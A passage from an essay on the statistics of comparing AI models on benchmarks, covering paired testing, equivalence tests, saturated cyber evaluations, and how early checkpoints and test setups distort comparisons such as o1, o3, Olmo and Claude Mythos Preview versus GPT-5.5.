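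These figures are optimistic because they assume that the items are independent, and benchmarks often contain several versions of the same problem or many tasks from one software project. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect. On a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. The effect was smaller for software tasks, where 40 tasks from two projects in SWE-bench Verified gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

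### Giving both models the same items

Testers can do much better by giving both models the same items and comparing the answers one by one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on an item, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}.$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. An unpaired comparison omits it, and so treats a run of hard items as if it lowered only one model's score, even though both models were tested on those items.

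In the table's third row, pairing, which means giving both models the same items, reduces the 7,900 to about 1,600. Both models fail the faulty items, so those items add nothing to the difference between their scores, and nearly all of the 1,600 are needed to measure the solvable part of the test. Pairing wouldn't reduce the 1,500 in the second row, because every item there is equally difficult. In real benchmarks, some items are harder than others for both models, so pairing helps. In Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, it removes a third of the variance, and detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions instead of about 1,450. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

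Repeating each question also helps, but the gain is limited. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond. Asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats reduce it only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which 198 questions are in the test.

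Pairing and repetition help a tester measure a 1.1-point difference accurately, but they don't restore the 23-point gap. If all the items are so easy that the scores are 99.99% and 99.996%, no practical number of items will be enough to measure the difference.

### No significant difference is not no difference

People who publish leaderboards usually test whether one model's lead is statistically significant, and many leads are not. In one public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Those neighbours may be equally good, or the test may be too small to detect a difference.

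If the models at 98.2% and 99.3% each answer 66 items, the difference between their scores will be significant less than one time in ten. If they scored near the middle of the scale, the same gap in ability would produce a significant difference on 66 items four times in five. A journalist who reads "no significant difference" as "equally capable" would almost always be wrong here.

To support a claim of equality, a tester needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the true difference $d$ is at least as large, in either direction, as the margin $m$ that would matter in practice. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one against $d \geq m$ and the other against $d \leq -m$, and declares equivalence only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. A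 small, noisy benchmark gives a wide interval, so it will usually, and rightly, fail to establish equivalence.

Suppose two models, Heron and Kestrel, each attempt the same 1,000 programming tasks once, and the tester has set a margin of two points. Heron solves 910 and Kestrel solves 905, an observed difference of 0.5 points. Both solve 880 of the tasks, Heron alone solves 30, Kestrel alone solves 25, and neither solves the other 65.

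If the tester has only the totals, the standard error of the difference is 1.30 points and the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +2.6. The interval extends past +2, so the tester can't claim equivalence. With the item-by-item results, only the 55 tasks on which the models' results differ add noise. The standard error falls to 0.74 points and the interval runs from −0.7 to +1.7, so the tester can claim equivalence within two points, but not within one.

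The tester therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the scores and be able to defend it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because this is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, uses ten points. With that margin, all 12 models that scored above the floor count as equally good in the two languages. Four of them show statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but a difference can be real and still be too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin at which its data would pass. For Heron and Kestrel that would be about 1.7 points, and readers could decide whether a smaller difference matters to them.

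In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run more cheaply, is as good as the original. None of the 16 stated a numerical margin for equivalence in advance, and none included the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. Equal scores can also hide differences in which items each model gets right. Among 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public data, the two versions had identical scores in 145, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

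Singh also calculates that an equivalence test with a two-point margin needs 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, assuming typical disagreement between a compressed model and its original. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. But these figures are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. When two models are equal, both one-sided tests have to succeed, and the formula accounts for the risk of failure in only one. The actual power is 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

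An equivalence test doesn't solve the problem of saturation, and it can even make it worse. Two models with true success rates of 98.2% and 99.3% differ by less than two points, so with 2,000 items each they would pass the test about 80% of the time. They'd be "equivalent" despite a gap in ability that shows up as 50% against 73% on harder items. The test establishes only that the scores would stay close on further items of the same kind. That satisfies the fourth premise of the journalist's inference but not the second, that the benchmark could have shown a difference. (The saturation index has a related limit, since it has no term for ability.)

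### When a tie at the ceiling is enough

The differences in ability that a saturated test hides don't always matter. People usually want a model for particular tasks, and if a test covers exactly the task they care about, two models at its ceiling are equivalent for that use.

A library might want to copy dates from printed index cards into a catalogue. It tests Heron and Kestrel on a random sample of 5,000 of its cards, and both models get every card right. Each model's true error rate is then very probably below 0.06%. Heron may be much better at reading damaged medieval charters, but the library has none, so it can treat the models as equal and buy the cheaper one.

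The price difference can be large. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone who needed only tasks like these would have no reason to pay for Opus.

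But the argument works only for those tasks. On AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Even on familiar tasks, a model is "at the ceiling" only if its failure rate is low enough for the job. The models at 98.2% and 99.3% fail on about 18 and 7 items in a thousand, which may not matter to someone who checks every answer. But the difference compounds when a job consists of 32 such items in a row and a single failure ruins it. If failures are independent, the weaker model finishes that job 56% of the time and the stronger one 81%.

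The objection is much weaker when the question is what the most capable models could do, rather than whether they can do a particular job, because the tasks of interest are then harder than those in the test.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI reached this limit in 2026 with one of its main measures of hacking ability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80%. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

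The method is an application of the item response curve. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes an earlier version, which borrows from METR and uses human task time as a stand-in for difficulty. If $b$ is the logarithm of the task's length, then the 80% horizon $t$ satisfies

$$\ln t = \theta - \frac{\ln 4}{a},$$

since that is the difficulty at which the curve gives $P = 0.8$. The horizon therefore depends on two things: the length at which the model starts to fail and how sharply its success rate drops from there. The tester learns about both by watching the model fail.

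The best models rarely failed AISI's tasks. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, in a newer checkpoint than the one in AISI's first report on the model, completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. If a model solves everything, a success curve that starts to fall at 15 hours fits the results about as well as one that starts to fall at 15 days.

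Six tasks would be a small sample in any case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down for a perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 61% to 100% when a model solves all six tasks. Counting every attempt separately would make the interval look narrower, but repeated attempts at the same six tasks reveal little about how the model would do on other tasks. A model that could solve only 60% of tasks of this length would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

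The estimates are also weak because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Few experts attempted the six longest tasks, and an error in those times would move the top of the scale for every model.

To address this, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. The limit ends some runs before the model has finished, which produces the failures AISI needs to fit a curve. It also keeps new results comparable with old ones. But it produces few failures for the best models on the longest tasks, where failures are most needed. Mythos Preview still solved all six of these tasks every time, so its horizon has a large margin of error on the upper side. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one long task, which it didn't always complete under the limit but was capable of doing. The two models differed on that task in how many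 tokens they needed, which is useful to know but doesn't show a difference in ability.

The token limit also distorts the time-horizon scale. In its later analysis, AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished the 20-hour range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI had reported, which was 12 hours. AISI obtained the estimate with a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can therefore produce a finite horizon even when a model rarely fails.

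The limit distorts comparisons because it understates newer models more than older ones, which gain less from extra tokens. AISI estimates that for models released in the past year, the upward trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A limit that restores some differences between models can therefore hide others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range of budgets. This shows whether one model reaches the same level with fewer tokens or solves tasks that the other can't. It still requires tasks that are hard enough for the larger budgets, which AISI lacked.

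### Tests that are too hard

The item response curve is symmetrical, so a test that is too hard hides differences in the same way. Models four and five units below an item's difficulty solve it 1.8% and 0.7% of the time, and a tester again needs about 1,500 items per model to separate them. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite", so results from that category alone could not show that Astra was much stronger.

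Faulty items do less harm when scores are near zero. Nearly every attempt fails anyway, so making 5% of the items unsolvable raises the number of questions needed only to about 1,600. Guessing does more harm. If the questions are multiple-choice with four options and the models guess when they can't solve one, both scores rise to about 26%, and the tester needs about 42,000 questions.

A test scored on a single outcome can be too hard for one model and too easy for the next. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network. It took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in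 every run they completed. The success rate clearly separates the old model from the two new ones, but the new ones differ only in time and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

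## Early checkpoints and which version of a model was tested

Even a benchmark with the right spread of difficulty gives a misleading comparison if one of the scores comes from an early checkpoint, a version that the developer changed before release.

Even a small change between an early checkpoint and the released model can matter. On 1,000 tasks, the tester of Heron and Kestrel put Heron's lead between −0.7 and +1.7 points, and could claim that the two models were equivalent within two points. Suppose the Kestrel tested was an early checkpoint, and further training changes its score by $\delta$ points before release. The interval for Heron's lead over the released Kestrel then shifts by $-\delta$, and the claim of equivalence holds only if $\delta$ is between −0.3 and +1.3. Running the early Kestrel on another 10,000 tasks would not measure $\delta$.

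### What changes before release

Most of the late changes happen in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems repeatedly, and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of well-followed requests. It can raise scores without improving the model's skill in the subject, because a model can fail tasks it could otherwise solve if it misuses a tool or puts its answer in the wrong place. Safety training can also lower scores indirectly. A model that has learned to decline hacking requests does badly on a hacking test, although it may still know how to do the tasks.

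Developers also merge checkpoints by averaging their weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes every stage of its Olmo models' training. Two parallel training runs of a model with 32 billion weights scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics benchmarks, and the merged model scored 69.7. The institute then trained the merged model to handle longer documents, and its mathematics score fell to 61.4. Someone who tested the merged model before that last stage would have overestimated the finished base model's score by about eight points.

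### Why outside testers get an early version

The main reason is lack of time. The institute took about 56 days to train and evaluate Olmo 3 Think, the first reasoning model it built on that base, and post-training took only the last nine. A tester who received the newest weights ten days before the end would have had a model with no post-training, and one who waited for the final weights would have had no time to test them before the release. Some tests are also too slow to repeat just before a release, such as GPT-6 Astra's runs of nearly two days on AISI's newest cyber range.

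Developers usually give testers access voluntarily, so they decide which version to provide, with which safeguards and for how long. *OpenAI o1*, a forum post on the launch of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, quotes METR as saying it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" while it had access.

Giving testers early versions also lets them find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But because the developer can still change the model after an early test, the results may no longer describe the model at release.

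Training can even continue after a release. The institute released Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, kept its best run going for another 21 days on 224 processors, and released the result, after 2,300 steps, as Olmo 3.1 Think. (In that case the new version at least got a new number. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview under one name.)

### How much scores change

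*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run of 10,400 steps by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. During the run, the accuracy of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers during training from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extending the earlier part of the curve, because it came from the developer's decision to change the limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the accuracy of a model with 32 billion weights rose from near zero to 50% on the same competition.

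These gains take little computation compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much as its pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). But both records start from models that had barely learned to reason through a problem, and outside testers usually get a model further along in training. The 62 points that R1-Zero gained are therefore closer to the worst-case error from testing an early checkpoint than to a typical one.

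The two Olmo versions are a better guide because both were finished models that the institute thought good enough to release. The table gives their scores and, where Ettinger and colleagues report it, the typical standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 (750 steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 steps) | Change | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 | not given |
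| Safety tests | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 | not given |
| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 | not given |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH | 96.1 | 96.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 91.4 | 91.5 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 | 1.5 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 | 1.2 |

Across the 17 benchmarks, 12 scores rose and five fell. The drop on GPQA could easily be noise, and Ettinger and colleagues list a second GPQA score for Olmo 3.1, 57.5. The drop on AlpacaEval is too large to dismiss as noise. The researchers stopped the run because they ran out of computing power, and they note that performance was still improving.

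MATH is close to saturated for these models, and its scores barely changed over the extra 1,550 steps, while the same steps added 20 points on IFBench. Benchmark saturation and early-checkpoint confounds can therefore mask each other. Someone who used MATH to check whether the extra steps mattered would have concluded that they didn't.

The error in an early checkpoint's score depends on which stage of training is still missing. DeepSeek tested three intermediate versions of its main model, DeepSeek-R1: Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test, they scored 59.0%, 74.0% and 78.1%, so Dev3 was already close to the finished R1's 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, however, Dev3 scored 62.1% and R1 scored 87.6%. The last stage of training was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek waited until the final 400 to add rewards for answers that people prefer. Those 400 steps probably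 account for much of the AlpacaEval gain. On one of the two tests of factual knowledge in the comparison, the score fell from 66.9% for Dev3 to 63.7% for R1.

### Predicting the later score

If scores rise along a smooth curve, a tester might correct an early score instead of repeating the test. Khatri and colleagues fit this curve to runs of reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

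$C$ is the computation spent so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, which is close to the value they report for their own training method, a model that starts at 30% and approaches 60% scores 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 54% at twice that computation, 58.2% at four times and 59.5% at eight times. A checkpoint taken after half the run's computation could therefore score about nine, four or one points below the release, depending on whether the developer stops at two, four or eight times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

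Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. But they measured those scores on problems held out from the training collection, so the test was of the same kind as the training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried the method on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Predictions held up for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning. Two formulas, one with a ceiling and one without, fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well but then diverged, and each was the better predictor for one of the two runs.

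An outside tester is in a worse position than either group, because the correction needs scores from many checkpoints and a record of the computation used to produce each one. The tester usually has one or two checkpoints and no such record. The tester also doesn't know when the developer will stop training, or whether it will change the method, as DeepSeek did at step 8,200.

The order of two models can also change as training continues. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that lead when compute is limited fall behind when there is more of it. Letting a model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer during training, instead of 14,000, slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. If two companies made different choices of this kind, comparing their early checkpoints could put the wrong model ahead.

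### Neighbouring checkpoints

Apart from drift, which is a real change between stages of training, a single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative of its own stage. Weights fluctuate during training, so some saved copies perform worse than others by chance.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, measured this in pretraining, on their own models with one to eight billion weights. They used a statistic called Kendall's $\tau$ to check how well the order of a run's checkpoints in time matched the order of their scores. The share of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher is $(1+\tau)/2$, so $\tau$ is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and 0 if it does so half the time.

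On CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, $\tau$ was 0.705, so the later of two checkpoints scored higher 85% of the time. It scored higher 62% of the time on MMLU and only 54% of the time on MATH, barely better than chance. A tester could therefore have learned very little from MATH scores about which of two checkpoints had more training.

Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints helps. If the random errors in the weights of $N$ checkpoints are independent, averaging divides the variance of those errors by $N$. When Wang and colleagues averaged four checkpoints at a time, the figure for MATH rose from 54% to 70%, and most other benchmarks improved too, although MMLU got slightly worse. Outside testers can seldom do this because developers of closed models don't release the weights.

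These numbers probably overstate the problem for frontier models, because the models tested were small and pretraining checkpoints follow instructions poorly, which adds noise. Reinforcement learning seems steadier. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points in either direction. That is still as large as the margin in the Heron and Kestrel example. A careful tester would treat a two-point gap between single checkpoints as weak evidence about the two training programmes behind them, even if the test has enough questions to make the gap statistically significant.

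### OpenAI's o1 system card

In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 together with a system card. Readers soon noticed that, according to the card, o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several of OpenAI's tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its Preparedness Framework evaluations, which check for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions than the released version. Roon said that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

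Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI releases in detail, collected these statements in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected strongly. He had drafted a whole review before he realised that much of the card described a different model. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released o1 and had no substantive answer two days later.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, which covers a later and smaller reasoning model, gives the clearest case for carrying results over. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint as well as the launched one. It says that both have the same base model and that the launched one includes only small, incremental improvements from post-training. It concluded that its risk recommendations from red teaming (attempts by people to make the model misbehave) and the results of two persuasion studies with human participants remained valid. It ran all the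 other evaluations on the launched version. The results it carried over depend on people's time, which makes them the hardest to repeat in the last days before a launch.

In defending the o1 card, Roon also argued that the Preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous rather than to advertise its capabilities. He added that OpenAI was having to write these cards more and more often. If a model falls far short of being dangerous, a somewhat better version will too, so the exact score doesn't matter.

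Mowshowitz thinks testing a weaker version is a bigger problem when the purpose is to certify that a model is safe, because that requires an upper bound on what the model can do. A capability test gives only a lower bound, since better tools or prompts might bring out more, as OpenAI acknowledges in a passage of the card that he quotes. Testing a weaker version lowers that bound further. On this view, Roon's assurance that the released o1 is better is a reason to trust the safety results less.

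The kind of improvement also matters, because better instruction following can decide the result in tests where a model has to use tools over many steps. METR, which also tested o1, judged that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. (Mowshowitz assumed that METR had the final version, but couldn't confirm it.) If a hypothetical model completes 30% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, fixing half of the spurious ones could raise its score to about 55% without any gain in underlying skill.

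An unchanged base model doesn't guarantee a small change either. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 share a base model and even a reinforcement learning run, yet their IFBench scores differ by 20 points. OpenAI may well have done much less training between its two checkpoints than the Allen Institute did, in which case "incremental" would be accurate, but we can't tell from that word alone how much the model changed.

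Comparing both checkpoints' scores on the same dangerous-capability tasks, with the same tools and budget, would resolve most of the question. If the scores differed by no more than a margin chosen in advance, OpenAI would be right that the changes were incremental for those tests. OpenAI could also be right about safety even if the scores differed by more. Suppose a score of 60% would be worrying, the early version scored 10%, and repeating a sample of tasks puts the release at no more than 25%. The release might then score more than twice as high as the early version and still be clearly below the worrying level. If the early version had scored 50%, even a modest improvement would require repeating the full test.

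The mistakes probably mattered little in practice for o1 itself. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if OpenAI had rated o1 one level too low in some category, but he would have been surprised if any category had deserved a "High" rating. His main complaint is that the same mistakes could let a more dangerous model through, and I think the evidence on late training supports him on that point.

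### OpenAI's o3, where the early version scored higher

OpenAI's o3, its next large reasoning model after o1, shows that an early score is not always too low, though Roon's account of o1 might suggest otherwise. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, scored a preview of o3 on the first version of ARC-AGI and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

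| Version | Compute setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | low | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | high (172 times as much) | 87.5% |
| Release, April 2025 | low | 41% |
| Release, April 2025 | medium | 53% |
| Release, April 2025 | high | no valid score |

The preview's score overestimated the released o3's by at least 22 points. Missing answers can't account for the whole gap. At the medium setting, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, but even if all seven had been correct, its score would have been only 60%.

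It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the version. Write $S(v,c)$ for the score that version $v$ would get under conditions $c$, with $e$ for the early version and $r$ for the release. The gap between an early score and a later one then has two parts:

$$S(r,c_2) - S(e,c_1) = [S(r,c_1) - S(e,c_1)] + [S(r,c_2) - S(r,c_1)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the version under fixed conditions, and the second is the effect of changing the conditions for a fixed version. To separate them, ARC Prize would have needed $S(r,c_1)$, the released model's score with the preview's computing power, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 doesn't offer that much. Comparing runs labeled "low" wouldn't separate the effects either, because the preview and the release use different scales.

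More computing power raised the preview's score by about 12 points, and the release's score rose by about the same amount between its low and medium settings. The release's high setting might have narrowed the gap further, but at that setting the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Its full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63 tasks.

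OpenAI also confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The release could process images and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the release had no direct training on it. The preview may therefore have been better at these puzzles without being more capable in general.

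The o3 case shows that an early score can be far too high as a forecast, but it doesn't show that later training made the model worse. Open training records are better evidence that later training can do this, because they compare versions under the same conditions. Olmo 3.1 lost five points on AlpacaEval, and the Olmo base model lost eight points in mathematics when it was trained to handle longer documents. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one improved and the other got worse.

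Whether a model's score rises or falls with training can even depend on the metric. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model became more likely to solve a problem on the first try as training went on, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. The share solved in many attempts might matter more to an attacker who can keep retrying.

The bias therefore has no fixed direction, so adding a few points to every early score would not correct it. If a developer is still training a model on the skill being tested, it is reasonable to guess that the release will score higher, as Olmo 3.1 did on 12 of 17 benchmarks. Such a guess applies only to one model and one test.

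### Same model, different setup

Test conditions can change a model's score greatly even when the version stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model on the interactive test ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

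The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that isn't the main cause of the gap between them. At the highest level, the model scores 62.7% without the adapted setup and 98.6% with it. At the low level, the same weights score 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of about 80 points. The adapted setup was also cheaper and about 3.7 times as fast.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Comparing the old model's 99.9% with the new model's 70.3% would suggest a loss of about 30 points, but those scores come from different setups. With the setup held fixed, the new version gained 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 on the adapted one. Both versions score too close to 100% with the adapted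 setup to be told apart, but the standard setup still separates them, so whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for these models depends on the software around them.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted setup to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither gives the "real" score, and ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

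A difference in setup is usually easier to correct than an early-checkpoint confound. A tester who still has access to the model can rerun it under the other setup. If the versions differ, the tester can run the released model but may no longer have access to the early checkpoint. Without it, the tester can't find out how much of a surprising change in results is due to further training.

### What to report and when to test again

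Readers can use a score in a comparison only if they know what was tested. To know that, they need four pieces of information, and a product name doesn't reliably provide any of them.

A report should give the exact identifier of the version tested and state whether that version is publicly available. OpenAI's card for o3-mini does this well, naming both checkpoints and listing which results come from the earlier one. The test date also matters because models can change after launch. OpenAI warns in the same card that the production model may score differently after system updates. It also notes that the comparison figures for older models come from their latest versions, which readers need to know before comparing them with older results from other sources.

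The settings include the token budget, the scaffold, the level of reasoning effort and the number of attempts. If there are several layers of safeguards, the report should say which ones were on. A model can refuse a request because of its own training, or a separate classifier can block it. SecureBio tested an early GPT-6.2 Astra without the outer classifiers, so the test measured only the model's own refusals. If the service passes blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5.2, the report should give the share of tasks on which that happened.

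Repeating every test on every new checkpoint would be impractical, so testers need a way to choose which tests to repeat. Apart from any legal duty, the strongest reason to repeat a test is that the developer has since trained the model on the skill being tested, or on something the test depends on, such as tool use. Another reason is that the conclusion depends on a narrow margin. The claim that Heron and Kestrel are equivalent within two points fails if Kestrel improves by 1.4 points, which is less than the change on many of the Olmo benchmarks, but a 40-point lead would remain after most late changes. Tests of refusals should always include the version and safeguards that the developer will launch, because a developer can change these in days, often in response to the tests themselves.

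A partial retest can often show whether a full one is needed. The tester gives both checkpoints the same tasks and looks only at those where the results differ. If the results differ on 10% of tasks, running each checkpoint once on about 300 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of five percentage points. The sample has to come from tasks that the early version sometimes fails and sometimes solves. Tasks like those in MATH, for example, would not distinguish Olmo 3 from Olmo 3.1.

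## How Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came to look alike

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to about 40 organisations, including the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 publicly on 23 April, and within three weeks journalists and security experts were writing that the two models were about equally good at hacking. Sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

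The comparison relied mostly on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Several of the other benchmarks used to compare the models were close to saturated.

### AISI's scores from April to May

UK AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. It never completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI points out that the model got stuck on the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial systems, so the result didn't show a weakness with those systems. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, the model succeeded 73% of the time.

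AISI's first figures for GPT-5.5 appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). AISI published its own account a week later, on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the scores for both models. AISI reported on both models again on 13 May, using a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Published | Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed | Expert tasks |
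|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | never | 73% |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | never | 66.7% |
| 30 April | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | never | 68.6% |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | never | 71.4% |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | no new figure |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never | no new figure |

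Even before the retest, the scores on the expert tasks changed enough to reverse the models' order. Mythos Preview led by six percentage points in the figures available on 23 April, and GPT-5.5 led by three in those of 30 April. The margins of error in OpenAI's card match a test of 21 tasks, and all four percentages fit five attempts at each task. If so, Mythos Preview would have gone from 77 successes in 105 attempts to 72, and GPT-5.5 from 70 to 75. Regrading, repeated runs or a small change of setup could each have changed the results of five attempts.

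### What people concluded

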